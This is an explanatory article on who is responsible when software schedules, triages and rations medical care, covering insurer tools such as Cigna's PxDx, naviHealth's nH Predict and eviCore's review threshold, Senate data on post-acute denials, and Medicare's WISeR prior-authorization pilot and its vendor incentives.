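# Who is responsible when AI schedules, triages and rations medical care

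## What is rationing, and where does software now do it?

Rationing health care means withholding or delaying beneficial care because supply or money is limited. Every health system does it, through prices, waiting lists, coverage rules or the private judgement of doctors. Insurers, hospitals and governments now use software to help decide who gets a kidney, a scan, a stay in a nursing home or an hour of help with washing and dressing. An allocation algorithm is any software that ranks patients or determines who gets care, when they get it or how much they get, whether it uses a fixed points rule or a model trained on past records.

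Writers on rationing disagree about how broadly to define it. *Our Certain Fate* (Maynard and Bloor, 1998) approvingly quotes the economist Alan Williams, for whom rationing occurs whenever someone is "denied (or simply not offered)" a treatment that they want and that everyone agrees would do some good. The encyclopedia entry *Healthcare Resources, Allocation of* reports that others use the word only when an explicit policy or decision bars a patient from treatment. The broader definition fits software better, because a booking system may move a patient to the back of a queue without ever sending anything that looks like a refusal.

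Both usages require that the care would help. In *Rationing in healthcare*, a review of the economic literature, Berezowski, Czapla and colleagues (2023) found general agreement that rationing denies patients potentially beneficial treatment because resources are scarce. Stopping a useless operation is therefore not rationing. Hurst and Danis (2007) point out in *A Framework for Rationing by Clinical Judgment* that withholding a treatment that would do the patient more harm than good is not rationing either. It is rationing to withhold a treatment that would do a little good, but too little to justify its price.

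### Too few beds, or a refusal to pay

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. Giving the bed to one patient means the other goes without. Organs and specialist appointments in any given week are limited in the same way. According to an article in Health Progress, a Catholic health care journal, rationing is justified only when the scarcity is real and the method is fair. In its example, lead in a town's water supply makes safe water scarce, and officials may fairly distribute bottles by family need, but not by income or race.

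Now suppose the nursing home has an empty room and the patient's doctor has ordered a stay there, but the payer (the insurer or public programme that pays for care) declines to cover it. No other patient is waiting for the room.

Money is limited too, which is a reasonable objection to separating these cases. Maynard and Bloor insist that every treatment has an opportunity cost, meaning the good that the same resources would have done for another patient, and a public service with a fixed yearly budget does divide a fixed supply. But such a service can limit in advance what it promises, by leaving a drug off its list or capping the number of visits. Setting such limits is rationing, and citizens can argue about it as policy. Once the promise covers a treatment and the patient meets the conditions, the payer has already made its choice. Refusing then breaks a duty, because the patient has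 paid premiums or holds a legal right, and the payer owes the money whatever else it would like to do with it.

Hurst and Danis devised a test for doctors at the bedside that also helps here. They hold that one patient's sacrifice for others is fair only in a closed system, where the others would make the same sacrifice in return. A transplant waiting list can meet that condition, but a refused insurance claim meets it only if the money saved pays for other members' care rather than becoming profit.

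When payers refuse care, they usually say that it isn't medically necessary, the standard it must meet to be covered, rather than admit that they owe it. The standard is loose enough that a doctor and a reviewer can honestly disagree, and that cost can influence the decision. So someone has to look at the patient's records, not just the refusal letter, to tell whether the payer has broken a duty or has correctly declined to fund useless care.

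### Published rules and unstated choices

Explicit rationing follows a stated policy. *A Theoretical Framework of Implicit Care Rationing*, a study of Australian aged care, describes formal guidelines based on principles such as cost-effectiveness and population need, and notes that policymakers often prefer them because they are transparent. Implicit rationing happens without a stated rule, as when a doctor does not mention the expensive option, or a manager leaves a post vacant and the queue grows. The literature defines bedside rationing as a physician withholding a beneficial service because of its cost to someone other than the patient. *Hidden bedside rationing in the Netherlands*, a survey of hospital physicians, adopts this definition.

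In the early decades of Britain's National Health Service, doctors did most of the rationing quietly. Maynard and Bloor think this was a mistake, because doctors who don't have to state their criteria treat similar patients very differently, and patients who don't know the criteria cannot question them. They also cite Doyal, who considers explicit criteria essential to managing health care morally.

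There is a reasonable case for leaving rationing criteria unstated. Two eighty-year-olds with the same diagnosis can differ in frailty and in how much they want the operation, and a fixed rule will sometimes favour the one who wants it less. Hurst and Danis expect that rules written beforehand will always miss some cases. Even Maynard and Bloor concede that a little equivocation may leave patients more content than harsh clarity, and they report Coast's plea for evaluation before anyone rushes into explicit schemes. But discretion rewards patients who know how to push, and it lets a doctor's social prejudices pass for medical judgement. All the Norwegian clinicians interviewed for *Rationing cancer treatment* endorsed the explicit criteria that underlie Norway's legal right to necessary care, yet they also spoke of their concern for the patient in front of them and their distrust of the central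 process.

Software shares features with both explicit rules and individual discretion. It applies one formula to everybody, as an explicit rule does. But if the vendor (the company that builds or runs the algorithm) keeps the formula confidential, patients and their doctors can't examine it any more than they could a doctor's private hunch. Hurst and Danis list consistency and explicitness as separate requirements of fair rationing, and a secret formula can be consistent without being explicit. Such a formula also lacks the main advantage of discretion, a clinician's ability to notice what is unusual about a case.

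### From data to appeal

Most allocation algorithms follow the same steps. The software starts with data such as diagnoses, test results, old bills and missed appointments. It uses them to predict a quantity, such as the chance of death within a year or the number of days a patient will need in a nursing home. Software that applies a fixed rule may instead count something already known, like months on the waiting list. The software then converts the quantity into a score, often after combining it with other quantities.

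The next step is either a ranking or a cut-off. A ranking suits a fixed supply. If there are twenty places, the top twenty patients get them, so each patient's result depends on who else is waiting. A cut-off compares each patient with a set number. Whoever picks the number determines how many people fail, and one patient's failure doesn't move anyone else up. Coverage decisions generally use a cut-off, because the payer considers each request alone.

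After that, a person signs off or overrides the software. The patient receives notice of the decision and may appeal, or ask for a review. These later steps are where someone would catch an earlier mistake. A wrong diagnosis code is easy to correct if the patient hears about it, but it may never be corrected if the only notice is a later appointment date.

### One hundred patients and twenty places

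The choice of what to predict affects who gets care more than any other step. In an invented example, a hospital has 20 places in a programme of close follow-up after discharge, and 100 patients want one. They fall into five groups of 20, and every prediction about them is exactly right.

| Group | Survive the year without a place | Survive the year with a place | Gain in survival | Expected spending next year |
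|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95% | 5 points | $8,000 |
| B | 50% | 80% | 30 points | $20,000 |
| C | 20% | 30% | 10 points | $45,000 |
| D | 70% | 85% | 15 points | $60,000 |
| E | 60% | 70% | 10 points | $12,000 |

If the hospital ranks patients by how likely they are to survive if given a place, group A gets all twenty places and the programme saves one life (20 × 5%). If it ranks them by predicted cost, highest first, hoping to prevent expensive admissions, group D gets the places and the programme saves three. If it ranks them by benefit, meaning how much a place improves their chance of survival, group B gets the places and the programme saves six. If it wants to help the worst off, it chooses group C, where 16 of the 20 will die without a place, and the programme saves two. Group E gets no places under any of these rankings.

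Giving treatment to the patients who would benefit most saves the most lives, but it turns away the sickest patients for being too sick. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how language models handle transplant dilemmas, lists maximizing benefit, treating people equally and putting the worst off first among the principles in the ethical literature. It also cites controlled experiments in which people hesitate and disagree over such choices. Equal treatment might mean a lottery, which in this example would save 2.8 lives on average.

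*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes the same separation between prediction and allocation in a simulated emergency department, with 500 patients, 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds. The simulation holds the predictive model's accuracy fixed at an AUROC of 0.85, which means that if one patient who will deteriorate and one who will not are drawn at random, the model gives the first the higher risk 85% of the time. The value of giving a patient a slot or a bed is then

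$$V = w \times (q_0 - q_1)$$

Here $q_0$ is the patient's estimated risk of deteriorating without the slot or bed, $q_1$ is the risk with it, and $w$ is a weight for how severe the condition is. If we treat the gain in survival in the table as the reduction in risk, equal weights give the places to group B. If group C's weight is more than three times everyone else's, the places go to C. Somebody has to choose that weight, because no amount of patient data can determine it.

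Real predictions are also sometimes wrong, and less accurate for some people than for others. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) warns that when capacity is strictly limited, gaps in information between populations can make the allocation very unbalanced. A model with little data about a patient tends to predict something near the average, and when there are twenty places for a hundred people, a patient with an average score does not get one.

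### The main uses, and some American terms

Insurers use software to review requests for care and the bills that follow, a practice that KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes as growing. Clinics use predictions to fill their appointment books, and *A Predictive-Prescriptive Analytics Framework for Fair Computed Tomography Scheduling* (2026) applies this method to CT scans. In emergency triage, a score helps staff decide which patient to see first. Transplant services rank the candidates for each available organ. Some governments use a formula to turn an assessment of a disabled or elderly person into a weekly allowance of home-care hours.

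Many of the disputes over these systems come from the United States. Medicare is the country's federal public insurance, mainly for people over 65. The government runs traditional Medicare directly and pays private plans, called Medicare Advantage, to provide Medicare benefits. It pays these plans largely through a set sum per member, so a plan that spends less on care has more left over. Medicaid, a separate programme that the states run with federal money, covers people on low incomes and pays for a good deal of home care.

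Prior authorization is a payer's requirement that care be approved before it is given, and a denial is a payer's refusal to cover care, in whole or in part. Medicare Advantage plans use prior authorization routinely. In traditional Medicare, contractors checked claims before and after payment, but doctors needed permission in advance only for a short list of services, such as implanted spinal stimulators and recurring ambulance rides, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. In January 2026 a federal pilot in six states added more than a dozen procedures to the list and hired private technology companies to review the requests. Officials say prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs, but doctors and patients interviewed for *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) called the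 pilot "horrendous". The reviews are not rationing if they stop only useless procedures, but if they stop useful procedures that Medicare covers, they deny patients coverage the programme owes them.

### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose a payer's software scores a woman's request for nursing care after a stroke, and the score falls below the cut-off. A clinician who works for the payer signs the denial. The woman goes home, falls and breaks a hip. The question of who is responsible for the fall can have several answers because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a sea captain, which the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* retells. The captain held the winter storms responsible for the loss of his ship, and a court held him responsible for negligence.

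*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies Hart's distinctions to software. Causation is the easiest to establish, because a cause need only be a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to bring the harm about. The score, the signature and the choice of cut-off may therefore all be causes. The software has tasks but, unlike the clinician, cannot owe anyone a duty. The payer can also owe duties, since the law treats institutions as persons with duties of their own.

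Being answerable means owing the affected person an explanation. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, gives the example of a driver who has hit a parked car. The car's owner may demand an explanation before anyone knows whether the driver was at fault, and would be right to object if the driver shrugged and walked off. The payer likewise owes the woman an explanation from the moment it refuses her.

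Blame also usually requires that the person had some control over what happened and knew, or ought to have known, about it. A clinician who signed without opening the file is open to blame in a way that a colleague who carefully read the wrong records sent by the hospital is not. A person can be liable, meaning legally required to compensate someone or be punished, without being to blame. Duff mentions that an English court can convict someone of letting pollution into a river even if they had no way of knowing about it. He thinks that is unjust. Liability without blame is less troubling when the remedy is money. For example, an insurer that misreads a contract in good faith may still have to pay what the contract promised.

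Duff also distinguishes between having a justification for a harm and having only an excuse. A driver who hit the car to avoid running over a child has a justification, because it was the right thing to do. A driver whose well-maintained steering suddenly failed has only an excuse. A doctor who gives the last intensive-care bed to one of two patients owes the other an explanation, and can justify the choice if the method was fair, because the doctor could not have served both. A payer that refuses care it owes has no such justification. It may have an excuse, such as a misleading record, but it still owes the care.

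## How do insurers' automated reviews lead to a denial?

Insurers' software can make denials more common even if it never denies a request itself, because it affects which requests a doctor looks at and when. UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS (which owns Aetna), the three largest sellers of Medicare Advantage plans, have told Congress that their software can approve a request for care but cannot deny one, and that a doctor makes every final denial on grounds of medical necessity, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). Cigna's PxDx, naviHealth's nH Predict and eviCore's scoring can make denials more common in quite different ways.

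### PxDx: matching a procedure to a diagnosis

Cigna, an insurer that also administers health plans for employers, uses software called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") to check bills for treatment that patients have already had. A doctor's bill carries one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. For each procedure on the PxDx list, Cigna has chosen the diagnoses for which it will pay. If the diagnosis on the bill is one of these, Cigna pays without anyone examining the claim. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

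Accounts differ on what happens next. Former Cigna doctors told the news organisations ProPublica and the Capitol Forum, which investigated PxDx in 2023, that they signed the denials in batches without opening a patient's file. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, also said that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims. Cigna called that description incorrect. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company says a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. One of the former doctors also described clicking through 50 at a time, so the dispute is about what the doctor does with each claim.

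Someone at Cigna makes the value judgement earlier, when deciding which diagnoses justify a procedure. In 2014 the company was paying every claim for a test that detects nerve damage. In a presentation that ProPublica obtained, staff estimated that putting the test on the PxDx list would lead Cigna to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test, although staff also warned in the presentation that the refusals would "create a negative customer experience".

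Those estimates work out to about $135 saved per refused claim. Former executives said an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor both look at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. By that reckoning, it was cheaper for Cigna to pay these small claims than to review them in the ordinary way. PxDx made refusing them profitable by removing most of the review work.

Cigna has a reasonable defence of the design. It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost services, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. The review happens after treatment, so it doesn't delay care. A doctor who used the wrong code can resubmit the bill, and patients who stayed within Cigna's network usually owe nothing extra. Cigna also says the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs. All of this is compatible with the more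 than 300,000 refusals that ProPublica found in Cigna's records for two months of 2022. If 94% of claims were paid in those months, the system checked about five million.

A diagnosis code may not show why a doctor ordered a test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician with bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for it. Cigna accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes as grounds for that test, but a doctor testing for a disease can't bill the test under that disease before confirming it. An independent reviewer later judged the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

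Cigna (2023) described PxDx in July 2023 as software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". In its answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, which matters more to a patient than the label. Cigna is right that PxDx is not AI in the usual sense, since it matches codes and does not learn from data. But *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* (DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues), a staff report for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), defines a standard algorithm as a set of rules that solves a problem in a way fixed beforehand. PxDx fits that definition because it uses a list of accepted code pairs and a rule for handling the rest.

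### nH Predict: estimating how long a patient will stay

naviHealth manages post-acute care (nursing, rehabilitation or home care after a hospital stay) for Medicare Advantage plans. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare's parent, bought it in May 2020. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how many days the patient will spend in a skilled nursing facility. It also estimates how much physical function the patient will regain there and the risk of a return to hospital.

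A court filing, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), describes how staff use the estimate. A care coordinator, typically a nurse or a physical therapist, consults it when planning the patient's discharge and choosing the date of the next coverage review. On that date the coordinator collects records from the nursing facility, then either authorises more days or refers the case to a medical director, a physician who decides whether to deny care. Coordinators may not deny it themselves. UnitedHealth says that the medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

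Medicare's test for such a stay is whether the patient needs daily skilled care that, as a practical matter, only an inpatient facility can provide. An average from other patients cannot be used to determine this, because some of them needed longer than the average. Some past stays may also have ended because an insurer stopped paying rather than because the patient was ready to leave, in which case the estimate would reflect those earlier payment decisions.

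The tool could lead to denials even if UnitedHealth's statement that it does not use the tool to deny care is accurate. Suppose a coordinator would have reviewed a patient on day 24, but the estimate prompts a review on day 17. A physician who applies Medicare's criteria honestly now has an extra chance to find that the patient does not meet them. If the patient has recovered by day 17, ending coverage then is a legitimate saving, but in a borderline case the patient may lose a week of care because of a date based on other people's recoveries. Treating a typical length of stay as the time to start questioning coverage is therefore the value judgement in this design.

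Critics think the link between predicted stays and denials is much tighter than that. The Senate subcommittee obtained a naviHealth document that projected a stay of 16.6 days for one patient, and the patient's lawyer said naviHealth issued a denial on day 17. The match is striking, but it is only one case. Another insurer presumably provided the plan, because the patient entered the facility on 3 June 2019 and, according to UnitedHealth, naviHealth did not start working for UnitedHealthcare until July. The subcommittee also cites reporting by the health news site STAT that managers pressed staff to follow the predictions.

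A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 is harder to reconcile with the company's account. According to its notes, a coordinator completes nH Predict while the patient is still in hospital "to determine optimal" placement afterwards. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it suggested that the tool decided admissions. In the 2026 filing, UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that they used it for some part before then. The company wrote that filing to limit the documents it must give patients who are suing it, and the filing relies on statements by naviHealth staff.

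### eviCore: choosing how many requests to review

eviCore, which Cigna owns, reviews requests for scans, heart procedures, cancer treatment and other specialised care on behalf of more than 100 insurers. In 2024 ProPublica and the Capitol Forum described a scoring system that some insiders call "the dial". According to former employees, the software gives each request a score, which is its chance of approval. It approves requests that score above a threshold. The others go to nurses and doctors, who apply eviCore's guidelines, and only a doctor can issue a denial.

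eviCore can move the threshold. If it wants fewer denials, the former employees said, it can send for review only those requests that score below 75%. If it wants more, it can send everything below 95%. To see why this works, assume that the scores are accurate, so that a reviewer would approve a request with score $p_i$ with exactly that probability. The expected number of denials at threshold $t$ is then

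$$D(t) = \sum_{i:\,p_i < t} (1 - p_i)$$

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 requests, 600 score above 95%, 300 score between 75% and 95% (averaging 85%), and 100 score below 75% (averaging 50%). With the threshold at 75%, reviewers see 100 requests and deny 50. Raising it to 95% sends them 400 requests and nearly doubles denials, to 95, although the patients, guidelines and reviewers are the same.

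The extra 45 denials aren't necessarily wrong. If the reviewers are right about them, the insurer would have paid for 45 useless procedures under the lower threshold. Whoever sets a threshold has to weigh the cost and delay of reviewing good requests against the cost of paying for bad ones. eviCore's reported reasons for changing its threshold are troubling because they aren't evidence about what a patient needs. Former employees told ProPublica that the company increased reviews when it was not saving enough to justify its contracts, and reduced them when doctors or employers complained. Under some contracts, eviCore also keeps part or all of the difference when spending on a type of care is below an agreed sum.

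Cigna, responding on eviCore's behalf, said that eviCore uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and that the staff who develop them work separately from the reviewers. eviCore says it applies the same guidelines for every client. These statements could all be true even if the threshold changes, because changing it affects only which requests the reviewers see.

The evidence that eviCore uses the dial to raise denials comes largely from anonymous sources, and the available denial rates don't show whether it does. ProPublica calculated that eviCore had fully or partly refused almost 20% of requests in Arkansas since 2021, compared with about 7% for Medicare Advantage plans in 2022. But eviCore specialises in expensive procedures, while the Medicare Advantage figure covers all types of request. The Senate subcommittee found that at CVS, which sends eviCore more than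 60% of its prior authorization requests, denial rates for the services eviCore handles stayed stable from 2019 to 2022.

CVS's documents describe a similar choice of threshold. Its staff trained a model on past requests for inpatient admission to predict the chance of approval, and in 2019 they tested it at two settings. For Medicare Advantage members, "Maximize savings" produced a net gain of about $3.6 million, while "Maximize auto-approvals" produced a net loss of more than $400,000. The difference came from what CVS called mistakes, meaning automatic approvals of requests that its staff thought CVS should have denied. The mistake rate was 1.5% at the first setting and 2.1% at the second. This scoring treats the company's view of what to deny as correct, so if CVS had been refusing care that it owed, it would have counted approving that care as a mistake.

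A later CVS estimate, from October 2022, helps explain why an insurer would set such a threshold high. Automatically approving up to 174,000 inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff time, or about $76 each. The company's 225,000 denials of such admissions had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 each. On those averages, one mistaken approval cancels the savings from about 145 correct ones. In the 2019 tests, the mistake rate for post-acute admissions was 5.2%, ten times the rate for acute hospital admissions. Staff suggested automatically approving only 2% of Medicare Advantage post-acute requests. CVS did not start using the model until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities.

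### Software that reads the medical record

PxDx works on codes, but much of the information that decides a difficult case is in doctors' notes. Language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, can read and summarise those notes. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) lists the uses of AI in prior authorization that insurers reported to state regulators. Some insurers use it to check whether a file is complete or to extract information from scanned documents. Others use it to check whether medical records meet clinical criteria. The survey analysis does not separate language models from older text-reading software, so the list indicates which tasks insurers are automating, but not how many insurers use a language model.

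Insurers present these tools mainly as a way to approve care faster. At a meeting of state regulators, they predicted that AI and new data standards would raise the share of complete requests approved within minutes from about 20% to 80% in 2027, according to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards*. Their forecast does not cover the requests that fail.

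An older UnitedHealthcare tool shows how software that reads records could affect those requests. In 2021 a company committee approved Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which directed a nurse or doctor to the important evidence in a file. According to the committee's minutes, which the Senate subcommittee obtained, the tool was "never a valid source" for justifying an approval or denial, and the clinician had to verify the evidence. The tool cut six to ten minutes from each review. A clinician who saves that time by reading only the highlighted passages can miss evidence the software didn't highlight.

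Software that scans a record against clinical criteria makes more of the decision, because the criteria are often vague. One criterion that Humana uses for long-term hospital care is whether the patient's illness is "complex enough" to need it. When software marks such a criterion "met" or "not met", it makes most of the medical judgement before a doctor signs anything.

### Denials of post-acute care, 2019 to 2022

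The best figures on how denials changed while insurers were adopting such tools come from the Senate subcommittee, whose majority staff published them in October 2024. The staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents and obtained yearly counts of prior authorization requests from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. The table shows the share of requests that each insurer initially denied in 2019 and 2022. The combined rates for Humana and CVS are calculated from the counts for each type of facility.

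| Insurer | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation facility | Long-term acute care hospital | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% → 12.6% | 43.6% → 71.4% | 53.7% → 83.7% | 8.7% → 22.7% |
| Humana | 7.1% → 6.3% | 55.4% → 51.3% | 57.3% → 61.4% | about 21% → 25% |
| CVS | 18.8% → 19.7% | 39.3% → 48.1% | 61.7% → 72.5% | about 24% → 26% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all types of care hardly changed over the same years, rising from 7.3% to 7.6%. CVS's post-acute denial rate hardly changed either, but requests rose by 57.5% while membership grew by roughly 40%. Its denials therefore rose from about 36,000 to about 61,000 a year.

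This investigation found that in 2022 Humana denied post-acute requests at more than 16 times its overall denial rate. For UnitedHealthcare and CVS the ratio was about three. These ratios compare types of care within a single year, and rehabilitation and long-term hospitals have their own admission criteria. People sometimes cite the investigation for the claim that AI raised denials sixteenfold, which it did not find. The staff wrote that their evidence did not indicate how far Humana used automation to deny requests. AHCA, a trade group for nursing homes, also overstated the findings when it announced that the denials came "in large part" from systems that used AI.

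The ninefold rise in denials at UnitedHealthcare's skilled nursing facilities is a better reason to suspect software, because 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. But naviHealth also brought its own staff, forms and procedures. The pandemic also disrupted the figures, because Medicare relaxed some admission rules and some insurers suspended prior authorization in crowded areas. And a company that had decided to spend less on nursing care might buy a prediction tool and tighten its reviews in the same year, and then denials would rise even if the tool had no effect.

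Some of the data suggest that nH Predict was not the main cause. UnitedHealthcare's denial rates also rose by about 28 percentage points at rehabilitation facilities and 30 at long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth does not use the tool. Humana's denial rate for skilled nursing fell slightly, although it had been a naviHealth customer since 2017. But the table counts refusals to admit a patient, and the UnitedHealth patients who are suing had already been admitted when their coverage ended. If nH Predict mostly shortens stays, these figures would miss its effect.

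The evidence is more direct for another UnitedHealthcare tool, an "auto authorization" model that approved some requests and set the rest aside for review. Committee minutes from April 2021 record that initial testing produced faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. Staff attributed the increase to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The testing is stronger evidence than a trend over several years because it compared reviews with and without the tool, but the minutes do not give the size of the increase or show whether the extra denials were correct. Checking that would take an audit of patients' records like the federal inspector general's, which found that 13% of a sample of denied requests from 2019 had met Medicare's rules.

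Reviewers can also deny more requests without any new software. Late in 2021, Humana held training sessions for more than 100 reviewers that stressed the high cost of long-term hospitals. Its denial rate for those hospitals rose from 49.5% that year to 61.4% in 2022, though part of the rise may have been a return to earlier levels, since the rate was 57.3% before the pandemic.

A staged introduction would make a better test. CVS used an AI system called Post-Acute Analytics to monitor patients and reduce spending on skilled nursing. It introduced the system in Ohio and Kentucky first and had approved it for 16 states by late 2022. Comparing denials and lengths of stay in states using the system with those in states still waiting for it would separate its effect from nationwide changes. The Senate subcommittee published only the company's projected savings, which grew from $10–15 million over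 three years to $77.3 million. CVS ended the programme in 2023.

### How many insurers use AI for prior authorization

Sixteen states surveyed 93 health insurers through the NAIC in the winter of 2024–25. DeFrain and colleagues report that 84% of the insurers were using AI somewhere in their business. Humphreys reports that 29% had AI in production for prior authorization, the lowest share among the ten business areas in the survey.

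Higher figures are also cited. Of the 76 companies that sell individual health plans, 52 (68%) reported using, planning or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, and nine (12%) reported the same for denying them. The summary by DeFrain and colleagues, however, describes the 12% as companies that already use AI for denials. Nine is still notable because insurers often say that their software can only approve requests.

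The survey covered individual, employer and student plans, but not Medicare Advantage, where naviHealth operates. Its definition of AI also excluded software that follows fixed rules, so an insurer whose only automated review was a system like PxDx could truthfully answer that it used no AI.

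## What happened when Medicare paid AI vendors a share of the spending they averted?

A Medicare Advantage plan keeps much of what it doesn't spend on care. The contractors that process claims for traditional Medicare have no such reason to refuse, because the government pays them for the cost of their reviews. The six-state pilot mentioned earlier, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), changed this for a short list of procedures in January 2026. Under WISeR, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, pays the technology companies that review requests a percentage of what Medicare saves. In the first six months, doctors in the pilot states performed noticeably fewer of the procedures, and many waited weeks for answers that CMS had promised within three days. It isn't yet clear whether patients are worse off.

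### How a request moves through the pilot

WISeR should run until the end of 2031, with one vendor in each state. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) lists the vendors: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

The 13 services on the list include spinal steroid injections for back pain, surgery to fuse bones in the neck, several implanted nerve stimulators, "clean-out" surgery for arthritic knees, and skin substitutes (manufactured coverings for wounds that won't heal). According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency chose services that already had published coverage criteria, and left out emergency care and anything that would be dangerous to delay.

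A doctor sends the request to the vendor, which has three days to answer, or two if the case is urgent. Software alone can approve a request, but a human clinician must review every denial, which CMS calls a "non-affirmation". After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and can ask to discuss the case with one of the vendor's clinicians. A doctor can also skip the request, but Medicare then holds the bill for review before paying it.

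Patients can appeal only a denied claim, and there is no claim until after the procedure. A patient whose request fails can hope that a resubmission succeeds. Otherwise, they can appeal only if they first have the procedure, after the doctor has warned them in writing that Medicare may not pay, which rules out an appeal for anyone who can't risk the bill.

### The government's case

Traditional Medicare pays for each service separately, which rewards doctors and suppliers for ordering more. Yaver (2026) presents this argument for the pilot in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* before criticising it. CMS has cited an estimate that waste makes up about a quarter of American health spending. The agency also argues that checking whether care is needed protects patients, because a needless operation can cause pain, bleeding or infection.

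Skin substitutes are the government's best example. Traditional Medicare spent about $510 million on them in 2019 and $10.3 billion in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026). Federal inspectors had reported unusual billing and several cases of fraud, but most of the growth came from prices, as the average cost per service rose from $2,300 to $21,200. Prior authorization can stop a procedure but can't lower its price, which CMS addressed separately. On the day WISeR began, CMS introduced a fixed national rate of about $127 per square centimetre for most uses, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. It expects this to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%.

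That leaves much less for the pilot to save. KFF found that the WISeR services together made up 5.3% of traditional Medicare's spending on Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care, and that skin substitutes accounted for 83% of that amount. Spending on the other services rose only 6.6% in five years, more slowly than Part B spending as a whole. A procedure can be wasteful without becoming more common, but the argument from runaway growth doesn't apply to back injections.

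Most of the affected patients nevertheless want back injections and similar treatments. Nationally, 86% of the people who used a WISeR service in 2024 had an orthopaedic pain treatment, and only 9% had a skin substitute. About 207,500 people in the six states used at least one of the services that year, roughly 3% of those in traditional Medicare there. KFF expected the pilot's effect to be modest in its first year and larger if CMS adds services or states.

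### What one extra denial earns

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS calculates a vendor's pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim", as Hanson reports. The vendor's share can reach 20% of the savings, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group suing CMS for records about the pilot (Fierce Healthcare, *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*).

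CMS has several safeguards against wrongful denials. It takes back the vendor's payment if a patient wins an appeal, and it pays only once per patient however many times the doctor resubmits. It also audits decisions and lowers the pay of vendors with poor quality scores, though only by 5 to 10%, according to one of the documents that EFF obtained.

Suppose Medicare would have paid $17,000 for an implanted nerve stimulator. The figure is invented, though close to the $17,200 average that KFF reports for stimulator services. Let $P$ be that price, $s$ the vendor's share, $r$ the chance that the denial is later reversed, and $k$ the quality penalty. Before the cost of reviewing the request, one extra denial earns the vendor on average

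$$G = sP(1-r)(1-k)$$

With a 20% share, the results are:

| Chance of reversal | No penalty | 5% penalty | 10% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3,400 | $3,230 | $3,060 |
| 10% | $3,060 | $2,907 | $2,754 |
| 50% | $1,700 | $1,615 | $1,530 |
| 90% | $340 | $323 | $306 |

The chance of reversal affects the vendor's incentive far more than the penalty does. The vendor would gain little from wrongly refusing patients if nine in ten of them challenged the refusal and won, but it would keep nearly all of the $3,400 if almost all of them gave up. Patients who never have the procedure cannot win an appeal.

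The penalty is a stronger deterrent than it appears in the table if it lowers the vendor's pay for every denial, including the correct ones. A vendor that earns $3.4 million from 1,000 correct denials would earn about $3.2 million if it added 50 wrong ones, none of them reversed, and received a 10% penalty. If it added 200 wrong ones, it would earn about $3.7 million despite the penalty. The vendor comes out ahead once it makes more than about 111 wrong denials, or 222 if patients get half of them reversed. A penalty of this size therefore discourages a few wrong denials better than it discourages many. CMS can also remove a very inaccurate vendor from the pilot, and that threat may be a stronger deterrent than the penalty.

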